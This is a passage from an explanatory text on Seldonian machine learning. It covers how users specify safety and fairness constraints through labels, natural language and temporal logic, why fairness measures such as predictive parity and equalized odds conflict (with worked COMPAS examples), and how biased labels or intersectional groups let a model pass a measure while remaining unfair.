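The user no longer needs to know how to estimate anything, but still has to know what a given tolerance allows. A tolerance of 0.15 would allow a lender to approve 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women. It would also allow approval rates of 20 and 5 per cent, which make men four times as likely to get a loan. The data must also record each person's sex, or the toolkit cannot estimate the two rates.

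Hoag and colleagues designed the toolkit for cases where doctors, lawyers or hiring managers know what counts as unsafe or unfair but software engineers build the system. However, the users they mention were six groups of computer science graduate students, so their account gives little evidence about whether a hiring manager could use the interface correctly.

Hoag and colleagues also acknowledge that some unwanted behaviour is hard to express as a formula. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot broke a seven-year-old boy's finger during a match. Anyone watching could see that this was wrong, but a formula would have to use things the robot can measure, such as the position of its gripper and the force it applies. A limit on force alone might stop the robot from picking up pieces, so the formula would also have to distinguish a finger from a chess piece. They say that non-experts would struggle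 to write such a formula, and that the toolkit should still let them mark the behaviour as undesirable.

### Labelling past outcomes

Someone who can recognise a bad outcome can label it, and the algorithm can turn the labels into a measure. Thomas and colleagues used this method in their diabetes simulations. Let l_j(θ) be 1 if case j has an undesirable outcome under solution θ and 0 if it does not. Let θ_cur be the solution already in use. For each case, the algorithm calculates

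ĝ_j(θ) = l_j(θ) − l_j(θ_cur).

The expected value of a label that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1. If U stands for an undesirable outcome, the expected value of ĝ is therefore

g(θ) = Pr(U | θ) − Pr(U | θ_cur).

This is zero or less exactly when the new solution does not make the outcome more frequent. Putting it into the behavioural constraint gives

Pr( Pr(U | a(D)) ≤ Pr(U | θ_cur) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

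So the probability that the algorithm returns a solution that makes the outcome more frequent must be at most δ. The user has written no mathematics, but has accepted the current system as the standard. If the current system injures 8 per cent of patients, a new one that also injures 8 per cent is acceptable. UMass points out that the user can replace the second term with a constant p, which limits the frequency to p whatever the current system does.

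The amount of labelling a user must do depends on the task. For a decision policy, such as one that sets insulin doses, the user only has to label what happened in the records. For a classifier, the user may have to judge every prediction that the model could make for each person. With 1,000 loan applicants and two possible predictions, that is 2,000 judgements. In regression, the model could predict any number, so the user can't label every possibility and still has to write a formula that assigns the labels.

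Policies need fewer labels because the algorithm can use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the effects of a new policy from outcomes under the old one. Suppose the old policy gave a high dose 20 per cent of the time, and the user labelled 10 per cent of high-dose outcomes and 5 per cent of low-dose outcomes as bad. Overall, 6 per cent of outcomes under the old policy were bad. To evaluate a new policy that would give the high dose 60 per cent of the time, the algorithm counts each high-dose record three times as heavily (60/20) and each low-dose record half as heavily (40/80), which gives a rate of 8 per cent. The estimate of g is the difference, 0.02, so the new policy looks worse. As with Shifty, heavy weights widen the confidence bound on g.

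Labels carry no information about actions that the old policy never took. If the chess robot has never hurt anyone in the recorded matches, there is no injury to label. The user could label near misses instead, such as any contact with a player's hand, but would then need to decide what counts as one. A yes-or-no label also treats a bruise and a broken finger as equally bad. And because each label describes one outcome, the user would have to combine labels with an equation to express a gap between groups, for instance by comparing the share of bad outcomes among men and women.

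### Describing a restriction in ordinary language

UMass lists natural-language input as an open problem for Seldonian algorithms. Robotics researchers have gone further, using language models to translate instructions into constraints that other software enforces. These constraints usually apply to a robot's movements during a single run, and they do not provide a Seldonian guarantee about the trained solution.

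Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn spoken-style rules for a mobile robot into a fixed template. The template has fields for the type of rule, the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speeds for moving and turning. "Keep 0.25 m away from cars" becomes a distance limit, written here as g = 0.25 − distance to the nearest car. They gave the model twelve instructions five times each. It produced a correct constraint in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight.

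The user needs no technical knowledge, but the system can enforce only what fits the template. Feng and colleagues give the example "be quiet around the bed". The template has no field for noise, so the model has to turn the request into a limit on speed or distance. A slow robot with a loud motor would satisfy that limit and still wake the patient.

Other systems translate instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One version, signal temporal logic, also gives the margin by which a run satisfies or breaks a rule. Suppose a robot must always keep a cup at least 10 cm from a laptop, and at its closest the cup is 8 cm away. The margin is −2 cm, because an "always" rule is scored at the worst moment of the run. Reversing the sign gives a measure that is positive when the run breaks the rule.

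Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, used this logic for a robot arm, with a language model writing the formulas. They tested it on 49 simulated tasks with added restrictions, such as areas to avoid, steps to do in order and deadlines. The arm completed the task and obeyed every restriction in 80 per cent of cases. When the language model instead wrote a cost function for the controller to minimise, the success rate was 20 per cent. SmolVLA, a model that goes directly from instructions and camera images to movements, succeeded in 14 per cent. The large gap between the formula and the cost function fits the earlier evidence that penalties enforce limits unreliably. The system read the objects' positions directly from the simulator, so these results do not include errors in perception. The language model also had to build its formulas from a fixed library of conditions, such as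 whether the arm has grasped an object, so, as with the template, a user can't forbid anything the library can't describe.

Someone also has to check the translation. In *T3 Planner* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro translates instructions into signal temporal logic, and annotators who know formal methods check the syntax and meaning of the result. Most people who prefer to give instructions in ordinary language could not do this check.

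### Translations that are too strict or too loose

Translating rules into formulas can make them so strict that the robot can't do its job. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, describes systems that turn several reasonable rules into rigid formulas that contradict each other, so that no plan satisfies them all. One way to avoid this is to write conditional rules. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) uses rules such as "never touch a person while holding a knife" instead of "never touch a person". The unconditional rule would prevent a robot from helping someone out of a chair.

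Even a correct rule can be too strict once the robot applies it to what it sees. When Feng and colleagues tested vague instructions such as "be extra careful near stairs" in simulation, the robot never broke the rule but reached its goal in only 60 per cent of runs. In half of the failures, the robot had marked too large an area as forbidden. In the other half, the safety software kept overriding its route although a safe path existed. These figures are rough because the test covered only two such instructions, with five runs each. With more specific rules, about going beneath objects, the robot succeeded in 92 per cent of runs.

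*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) describes a system designed to handle such conflicts. One language model chooses a robot's actions, and another reviews completed runs and writes new rules in temporal logic. If the rules together forbid every action, the system falls back on a minimal hand-written set and later revises the rules that caused the problem. It also drops a rule if the first model proposes actions that break it too many times. With these rules, the system completed 25 per cent more household tasks than a planner without them. Dropping a rule makes sense if it is meant to save time, such as a rule against making a tool twice, but if a rule is meant to prevent injury, repeated proposals to break it may be a reason to keep it. A Seldonian algorithm would return NSF instead of relaxing the constraint.

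A translation can also be too loose, because people leave out conditions that seem obvious to them. Someone who asks a robot to heat soup is unlikely to tell it not to microwave a metal bowl. Kim and colleagues warn that a planner can then satisfy the formula while doing something the user would consider unsafe. *SPOC* (2026) compared planning with stated and unstated safety conditions. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, produced compliant plans in 4 per cent of cases when the conditions were explicit and in none when they were implicit. This is weak evidence about the effect of omitting conditions, since the model reached its goal in only about 9 per cent of cases even with explicit conditions. *SPOC* also reports that larger models could produce safe plans when the conditions were explicit.

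Kim and colleagues describe another way a formula can hold without protecting anyone. A rule of the form "if A happens, do B" is true whenever A never happens. For example, "if a person enters the room, stop" holds for an entire run if the robot's camera fails and the robot never detects a person.

Inactive robots cause a similar problem for measures based on the frequency of violations. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote safety rules in temporal logic for 200 household tasks and had a program check every run against them. Such a program could supply the labels for a Seldonian constraint without a person watching each run. Robot policies not trained on these tasks appeared safe in 78 to 83 per cent of runs, but in many runs they never touched the objects involved. When they did, they broke a rule in 30 to 54 per cent of runs. If a user defines g as the share of all runs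 with a violation, a robot that mostly does nothing will get a good score. To measure how safely the robot works, the user has to restrict g to runs in which the robot handles something.

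## How the choice of fairness measure decides which model passes

However users state their measure, they first have to decide which quantity should be equal between groups. Two fairness measures that sound alike can accept completely different models, and sometimes no model can satisfy both. Thomas and colleagues designed a hiring simulation that is simple enough to show this exactly.

### Two measures for one hiring problem

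In the simulation, half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. True aptitude, Y, averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, with a variance of 1 in each. A résumé score, X, equals Y plus random noise, which averages zero and also has a variance of 1. The model sees only the résumé score and predicts an aptitude of θ₁X, so the algorithm has to choose the slope θ₁. (It could also add a constant, but that would shift both groups' predictions equally and leave the gaps between them unchanged.)

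The average prediction is θ₁ in group A and −θ₁ in group B. The average error, prediction minus truth, is therefore θ₁ − 1 in A and 1 − θ₁ in B. Subtracting B from A gives the two gaps:

gap in mean errors = 2θ₁ − 2

gap in mean predictions = 2θ₁

The individual error is (θ₁ − 1)Y plus θ₁ times the noise. Since Y² averages 2 over all applicants and the squared noise averages 1,

mean squared error = 2(θ₁ − 1)² + θ₁².

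| Slope θ₁ | Gap in mean errors | Gap in mean predictions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The most accurate line has a slope of 2/3. Because résumés are noisy, this line pulls every prediction towards the overall average, so its predictions are too low for applicants in A and too high for those in B. A slope of 1 removes the gap in errors but widens the gap in predictions. A slope of 0 removes the gap in predictions by giving everyone the same one.

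Suppose the user's tolerance is 0.1. Lines with slopes from 0.95 to 1.05 pass a limit on the gap in errors, and lines with slopes from −0.05 to 0.05 pass a limit on the gap in predictions, so no line passes both. The lowest squared error is about 0.91 among lines that pass the first limit and 1.81 among lines that pass the second.

Thomas and colleagues reported a penalty weight of about 4.9 for a gap of 0.1, but the weight depends on how the penalty is written. Their supplement prints a penalty on the absolute size of the gap, for which the formulas above give a weight of only 0.85. A penalty on the squared gap would need a weight of about 4.25, so the experiment may have used a penalty closer to that form. To enforce a tolerance of 0.1 directly, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed about 10,000 applicants before it returned a model more often than not, and the strictly Seldonian one needed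 about 300,000.

If the algorithm may use group membership, it can improve both its accuracy and the gap in errors. The best prediction is 0.5 + 0.5X for group A and −0.5 + 0.5X for group B, which has no gap in errors and a squared error of 0.5. But two applicants with identical résumés get predictions one point apart because they belong to different groups. Many people would call that discrimination, and one definition on Thomas and colleagues' list forbids it by requiring the algorithm to train without access to group membership.

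A measure can also pass one model and fail another when both would lead to the same hires. Every line with a positive slope ranks the applicants in the same order, so an employer who interviews the top fifty would see the same fifty people whether the slope is 2/3 or 1. The slope matters if the employer compares predictions with a fixed bar. With a bar of 1, raising the slope from 2/3 to 1 increases the share of group A above the bar from 36 to 50 per cent, and the share of group B from 4 to 8 per cent.

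### Why no model can satisfy both measures

The conflict does not depend on straight lines or on this particular simulation. In any group, the average error is the average prediction minus the average true value. Subtracting one group from the other gives

gap in mean errors = gap in mean predictions − gap in true means.

If the gaps between groups in a model's mean prediction and mean error must both lie between −ε and ε, then ε must be at least half the gap in true means. In the hiring example the true gap is 2, so ε must be at least 1, on a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. When ε is exactly 1, the only line that passes has a slope of 1/2, and both of its gaps are as large as the user allows.

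More data or a larger model would not help, because the equation holds no matter how the model makes its predictions. Thomas and colleagues note that if a user asks for both gaps to be small, a Seldonian algorithm should return NSF with high probability.

### The student grades

Thomas and colleagues also limited the gap in mean errors between men and women among the Brazilian students, which was nearly 0.3 grade points with standard methods. They predicted each student's grade average after training on all the other students. With a tolerance of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, three quasi-Seldonian versions of linear regression kept the gap to 0.03 or less.

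A penalty with a weight of 0.1 hardly helped, leaving a gap of 0.26. A weight of 1 reduced the gap to 0.04, but the results varied enough that Thomas and colleagues judged the risk of exceeding 0.05 to be greater than δ. The quasi-Seldonian models had slightly higher squared error than the standard ones, and the team warns that a smaller gap does not mean better predictions for every student.

### Measures for yes-or-no predictions

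For classifiers, most group measures compare rates calculated from four counts: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Suppose a classifier assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group 1, 500 people are actually positive. The classifier correctly labels 400 of them positive, and wrongly labels 100 of the other 500 people positive. In group 2, 250 people are positive. The classifier correctly labels 200 of them positive, and wrongly labels 50 of the other 750 people positive.

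| Measure | Rate that should be equal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Positive predictions among everyone | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| Equal opportunity | False negatives among actual positives | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Predictive equality | False positives among actual negatives | 20% | 6.7% | 13.3 |
| Predictive parity | Correct predictions among positive predictions | 80% | 80% | 0 |
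| Equal negative predictive value | Correct predictions among negative predictions | 80% | 93.3% | 13.3 |
| Overall accuracy equality | Correct predictions among everyone | 80% | 90% | 10 |

With a tolerance of 5 points, this classifier passes equal opportunity and predictive parity and fails the other four. It would also fail equalized odds, which combines equal opportunity with predictive equality.

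Thomas and colleagues tested five definitions on the student data, where a positive prediction meant a grade average of at least 3.0. They allowed a gap of up to 0.15 for demographic parity and up to 0.2 each for equal opportunity and predictive equality. For equalized odds, they allowed the two error gaps to add up to 0.35. The fifth definition, which they call disparate impact, was the 80 per cent rule. The classifier in the table would pass the three measures based on error rates and fail the two based on positive rates.

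These tolerances are illustrative, and some are generous. A classifier could miss 10 per cent of the successful men and 30 per cent of the successful women and satisfy equal opportunity. Equalized odds ought to be stricter than equal opportunity, but under these tolerances a classifier with a false negative gap of 0.3 and a false positive gap of 0.04 would satisfy equalized odds and fail equal opportunity.

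The choice of measure also affected the comparison with other fairness software. The early version of Fairlearn that Thomas and colleagues used could enforce only demographic parity and equalized odds, so they had it enforce equalized odds in place of the other three measures. Fairness Constraints limits the covariance between group membership and a model's predictions, which is easier to optimise than the 80 per cent ratio but does not guarantee that the ratio is met. With small samples, both methods often returned unfair classifiers even under the definitions their designers had in mind, which is stronger evidence against them than their failure to meet limits they were not built to enforce.

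In Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E*, the toolkit's developers repeated the experiment with a newer version of Fairlearn. They ran 50 trials at each sample size instead of 250, and allowed a gap of 0.2 for demographic parity. The newer version came close to the best accuracy at almost every sample size, which the older version had never done, so the original accuracy comparison is out of date. But Fairlearn still broke the fairness limits, particularly the ratio limit, which it violated with high probability at most sample sizes. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm always met the limits but needed the most data before it returned a model.

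### Differences and ratios

Even after deciding which rates to compare, a user has to choose between their difference and their ratio. Suppose a company hires 2 per cent of male applicants and 1 per cent of female applicants. The difference is 0.01, well within a limit of 0.1. The ratio is 0.5, which fails the 80 per cent (four-fifths) rule. If the company hired 90 per cent of men and 75 per cent of women, the ratio would be 0.83 and pass, but the difference of 0.15 would fail.

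A limit on the difference between groups' selection rates is especially weak when a company selects few people. With a limit of 0.1, any two hiring rates below 10 per cent pass, even if one of them is zero. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) studies the ratio of groups' error rates or costs instead of the more common difference, so its results don't automatically apply to a limit on the difference. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that reporting only one measure can hide the trade-off practitioners most need to see.

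The ratio between two groups' rates depends on which outcome the user counts. If a company hires 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.5 for hiring but 0.99 for rejection, while the difference is 0.01 for both. In Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D*, a positive prediction means that a loan applicant is a high credit risk, so the ratio constraint compares how often the model labels men and women risky. If it labelled 10 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women risky, that ratio would be 0.5, but the ratio for those labelled safe, 90 and 80 per cent, would be 0.89. A lender who wants to apply the four-fifths rule to approvals would have to rewrite the constraint.

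The legal rule is also less rigid than the formula "ratio ≥ 0.8", which leaves out the rule's qualifications. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints the US regulation, under which federal agencies will "generally" treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider evidence from a longer period or from similar employers.

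When groups are small, chance alone can push the observed ratio below 0.8. If an employer hires men and women at the same rate of 50 per cent and ten of each apply, this will happen about 56 per cent of the time. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size. A Seldonian safety test also accounts for chance, but it passes a model only when the data give high confidence that the model is fair, so with ten people in each group it would almost certainly return NSF.

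### Why the classifier measures conflict

The classifier in the table had equal false negative rates and equal predictive values, but its false positive rate was three times as high in group 1. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this follows from the base rates. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV its positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Then

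FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The explanation starts with the true positives, which make up p(1 − FNR) of the group. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying these two quantities gives false positives as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p turns this into a share of the actual negatives.

With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the last two factors multiply to 0.2. A base rate of 50 per cent makes the first factor 1, so the false positive rate is 20 per cent. A base rate of 25 per cent makes the first factor 1/3, so the false positive rate is 6.7 per cent. If base rates differ between groups, a classifier that finds any true positives can have the same PPV, FNR and FPR across groups only if it makes no false positives.

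A designer can choose which of the three to leave unequal. Raising the false positive rate in group 2 to 20 per cent, while still missing 20 per cent of actual positives, would produce 150 false positives alongside the 200 true ones. The classifier would then satisfy equalized odds, but its positive predictions would be right 80 per cent of the time in group 1 and only 57 per cent in group 2.

### The dispute over COMPAS

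This conflict was behind a public argument in 2016. ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high risk. Among people who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to be labelled low risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label corresponded to a similar probability of reoffending for both groups.

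Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 of these defendants and found that both sides had described the data correctly. COMPAS approximately satisfied predictive parity at the cutoffs in dispute, but its error rates were far from equal. The recorded reoffending rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With those base rates, the identity implies that the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, even if PPV and FNR were equal. The lower false negative rate for Black defendants raised the ratio further.

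The arithmetic explains the pattern but does not make it harmless. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone labelled high risk a long penalty, t_max, and everyone else a short one, t_min. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is

(t_max − t_min) × (difference in false positive rates).

If people labelled high-risk serve twelve months and everyone else serves none, the 13.3-point gap in the table means that non-reoffenders in group 1 serve 1.6 months more on average. A model can satisfy predictive parity and still produce this difference. The gap would mean something different if a high-risk label led to help instead of punishment, but the analysis excludes such cases.

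### From labels to risk scores

Many systems produce a probability instead of a yes-or-no label, which allows finer distinctions between people. This does not remove the conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Among people in each group who receive a score of 0.7, for example, 70 per cent are in fact positive.
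- **Balance for the positive class.** People who are in fact positive have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who are in fact negative have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The main step is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. Let s₁ be the average score of actual positives and s₀ that of actual negatives, which the two balance conditions require to be the same in both groups. Then

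p = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀,

which rearranges to p(1 − s₁) = (1 − p)s₀. If s₁ is below 1, this fixes the ratio p/(1 − p), so both groups must have the same base rate. If the base rates differ, s₁ must be 1 and s₀ must be 0, which means that every score is correct. The proof applies equally to scores that come from a person's judgement.

Elzayn and Goldin (*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026) worked out how much unfairness must remain when prediction is imperfect. For scores that are calibrated over the whole population, they add up the failures of calibration within groups and the failures of balance, giving more weight to outcomes and scores that are common in both groups. The total equals the score's mean squared error times the difference between one group's share of the actual positives and its share of the actual negatives. In the earlier example, group 1 makes up 67 per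 cent of the positives and 40 per cent of the negatives, so the difference is 0.27.

Halving the squared error therefore halves the total, so better prediction can reduce these kinds of unfairness overall. When Elzayn and Goldin applied existing fairness methods to the COMPAS data, reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total grew because accuracy fell. However, violations in opposite directions offset each other in this total, so two models with the same total can treat people very differently.

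The result for yes-or-no outcomes does not always carry over to predicting a number. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's only input is whether a person's outcome is in the upper or lower half. It predicts 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. One group makes up 90 per cent of the upper half and 10 per cent of the lower half, but within each half the groups have the same distribution of outcomes. The predictions are calibrated and balanced, although the model is imperfect and the groups' average outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3. The groups' average predictions are also 0.7 and 0.3, so a user who wants equal average predictions would still reject the model.

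### Longer lists of measures

Researchers found conflicts of this kind long before machine learning became common. In the 1960s and 1970s, they proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and found that these could not all hold at once. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces this history and proves two broader results. The first concerns demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, each applied to the whole range of scores. When base rates differ between groups, no informative score can satisfy more than one of these three criteria unless it predicts perfectly.

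Their second result is that no finite list of fairness measures is enough to certify that a model is fair, even if base rates are equal. Each measure compares the groups' averages of some quantity, and two groups can match on every listed quantity but differ on another. For example, two groups of borrowers might have equal approval rates at the lender's present cutoff but very unequal ones if the lender raises it. Adding the approval rate at the higher cutoff to the list would still leave other cutoffs unchecked.

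This is a strong reason not to assume that a model is fair because it passed every test, but the theorem counts any detectable difference between the groups as a violation of some measure, and many such differences would trouble nobody. Matsui Smola and Smola show that a list of measures can always miss something, but they leave open whether a well-chosen list would miss anything important.

### Accepting small gaps

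One reply to the impossibility results is that exact equality is unnecessary. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) reports that a small margin of error allows many models with nearly equal FPR, FNR and PPV across groups, even when base rates differ moderately. It bases this on an analysis and experiments on five real datasets. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) presents a method that approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at the same time on the COMPAS data and on a set of income records.

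In the earlier example, with base rates of 50 and 25 per cent, suppose that gaps of up to 10 points are allowed. A classifier could then have a PPV of 85 per cent and an FNR of 25 per cent in group 1, and a PPV of 75 per cent and an FNR of 15 per cent in group 2. By the identity, the false positive rates are 13.2 and 9.4 per cent, so all three gaps are within the limit. The positive rates, about 44 and 28 per cent, are still too far apart for demographic parity. The base rates no longer rule out such a classifier, although real data might not allow one with exactly these rates.

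Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximate fairness requires the data to come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero. This is compatible with the more hopeful findings, which allow larger gaps. Whether a gap of 10 points is acceptable is a separate question. In the example, one in four positive predictions is wrong in group 2, compared with about one in seven in group 1. A person in group 2 who is refused a job or held in jail because of such an error may not consider these rates close enough.

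### Choosing a measure for the decision

Another reply is to choose the measure that suits the decision. Chouldechova thinks demographic parity suits employment and admissions, where the law or an institution's aims may call for accepting the same proportion of each group, but is hard to justify for predicting reoffending. The problem is clearer with a medical test. If a disease is twice as common in one group, diagnosing both groups at the same rate would mean missing sick people in one or treating healthy people in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend any one definition.

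How a prediction affects a person also depends on context. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, point out that a treatment with severe side effects helps patients who have the disease and harms those who don't. The usual measures give a positive decision the same value in both cases. Wilms and Heitz instead assign a benefit or harm to each combination of decision and true outcome, then compare the groups' averages. If treatment is worth +10 to a sick patient and −5 to a healthy one, a group in which 80 per cent of treated patients are sick gains an average of 7 per treated patient, and a group in which 50 per cent are sick gains 2.5.

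A fairness measure can also have an aim other than equality. Suppose a model makes errors for 10 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. Raising the first group's error rate to 20 per cent would satisfy a measure of equality without helping anyone. A user who cares most about the worst-off group could instead set g to the higher of the two error rates minus a limit. Both models would then get the same score, so the more accurate one would be chosen. Wilms and Heitz also cover rules that give extra weight to disadvantaged groups or require every group to reach a minimum level.

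The choice of fairness measure can change which individuals a decision-maker prefers within a group. Wilms and Heitz explain that the best rule for balancing usefulness against demographic parity or equal error rates sets a minimum probability of success for each group. With equal predictive values, the best rule can instead set a maximum. Suppose some applicants in one group have a 95 per cent chance of repaying a loan, and everyone else in both groups has an 80 per cent chance. A lender could equalise repayment rates among approved borrowers by refusing the safest applicants. This would satisfy equal predictive values, but those applicants would have good reason to call it unfair.

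### Looking beyond the decision

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that choosing or balancing measures accepts too much of the situation as given. In his view, the dilemma is troubling because an oppressed group more often has the attribute that counts against people, and because the institution punishes people who have it. Both conditions lie outside the model, and analysing only the moment of decision leaves them in place.

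Green's main example is pretrial detention. A perfectly accurate tool would have no false positives or false negatives, so it would satisfy both ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's. Given the recorded reoffending rates in Broward County, it would also label 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants high risk. Green attributes this difference to past and present discrimination. He argues that if courts jail everyone labelled high risk, they punish Black communities for conditions imposed on them, and that the tool's accuracy makes this look fair.

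He recommends two kinds of reform. One reduces the difference in risk, for example through better access to education, welfare and housing. The other reduces the harm a high-risk label does, by detaining fewer people or by responding to risk with support instead of jail. He cites jurisdictions that stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Algorithms might help with some of these reforms, but he does not assume a court needs one. Where neither condition is present, he accepts the ordinary mathematical measures.

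The impossibility results still hold under these reforms for any imperfect model and unequal base rates, but the reforms change the quantities in the equations. In Chouldechova's formula for average penalties, milder consequences shrink t_max − t_min, and closer base rates allow a smaller difference in false positive rates without giving up predictive parity. Someone who has to deliver a model next month can do little about base rates, but the court that ordered it can often decide what happens to the people the model labels high risk.

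## When a model passes the fairness measure and is still unfair

A safety test can show, with a chosen level of confidence, that a model satisfies g, but no amount of held-out data can establish whether g captures the unfairness the user objects to. Social scientists face the same problem whenever they measure something they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social science methods to machine learning. They call the concept being measured a construct, and construct validity is how well a measure captures it. For example, if a researcher uses income to measure socioeconomic status, a wealthy artist with a low income will be rated too low. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and look for several kinds of evidence for it. A good measure should give plausible results, cover the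 whole concept and nothing else, agree with established measures, and predict related facts that were not used to construct it. They also count the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity.

One example comes from US healthcare, where models choose patients for programmes that provide extra care. Many of these models use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. But less is spent on people with poor access to care than on others with the same need. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such model and found that only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar costs were not similarly healthy. If a user had required equal average errors in predicted cost, the model could still have passed, because its cost predictions might be equally accurate for both groups.

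Fairness is a construct too, and people disagree about what it means. In the COMPAS dispute, equal error rates and equal predictive values reflected different ideas of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing between them is a value judgment, and that presenting the choice as a mathematical question hides the value judgment from the people it affects most.

### Recorded outcomes that are already biased

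Most fairness measures for classifiers compare predictions with recorded outcomes. Suppose an employer's records include 200 qualified younger applicants and 200 qualified older ones. The employer called back all of the younger ones but only 140 of the older ones, and nobody unqualified. A model that copies these decisions exactly makes no errors on the records, so it satisfies equalized odds with a tolerance of zero. It also rejects 30 per cent of the qualified older applicants. More records of the same kind would only make the model more likely to pass the safety test.

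COMPAS has a similar problem. Its developers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest. If police arrest members of one group more readily, that difference will affect error rates based on arrests, and therefore g.

In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) used an earlier experiment on age discrimination to study the effect of biased labels. The experimenters had sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in eleven US cities, giving applicants of different ages comparable skills and experience. Employers called back 19 per cent of the applicants aged about 30 and 14 per cent of those aged about 50 or 65. The experiment's design largely rules out different qualifications as the cause of this gap, whereas they might explain a similar gap in ordinary hiring records.

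The researchers applied a common correction to the training data, deleting older applicants who had received no callback until both age groups had the same callback rate. They then trained classifiers to predict callbacks and compared false positive rates. Judged by the employers' actual decisions, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) seemed to favour older applicants by 3.1 percentage points.

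The researchers then repaired the labels in the test data. A separate model estimated how much each applicant's age had affected the chance of a callback. They took callbacks from younger applicants and gave them to older ones, starting with the cases where age had probably mattered most, until the two groups' callback rates were equal. The same random forest favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points when judged by the repaired labels. The gap for a neural network was 9.5 points, which the paper's abstract reports as about 10 per cent.

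The exact figures are uncertain because nobody knows which of the invented applicants deserved a callback, so the repaired labels are estimates. The classifiers were also weak, scoring about 0.58 to 0.59 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Still, the change of direction shows that a user who checks a model only against biased records may correct for the wrong group.

The formula for g can stay the same if the user can obtain better labels. When Sariola and colleagues repaired the training data as well, the random forest's gap fell from 4.2 points to 1.7, and its score fell by about one point out of 100. But this repair relies on an experiment in which both groups should have had equal callback rates. An equivalent for reoffending is hard to imagine, because an undetected crime leaves no record to correct. Demographic parity avoids the problem by ignoring recorded outcomes, but the user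 then has to judge that the groups should receive positive decisions at equal rates.

A model can also look fair because it performs its task badly. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that an AI résumé screener can appear neutral when it is not competent to assess candidates. A screener that picks candidates at random has equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups. Requiring a minimum accuracy as well would exclude such a screener, provided the labels used to calculate accuracy are sound.

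### Groups that the measure leaves out

A measure can also miss unfairness because it compares the wrong groups. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of four groups and approves the following numbers:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| White applicants | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Both races | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

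The lender's approval rate is 40 per cent for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants alike. The demographic parity gap is therefore zero by both sex and race. Yet the lender approves Black men three times as often as Black women.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) call this fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, and they found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. A later study by Kearns and colleagues, described in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), found that common fairness methods often satisfied constraints on single attributes but left substantial gaps for combinations of them.

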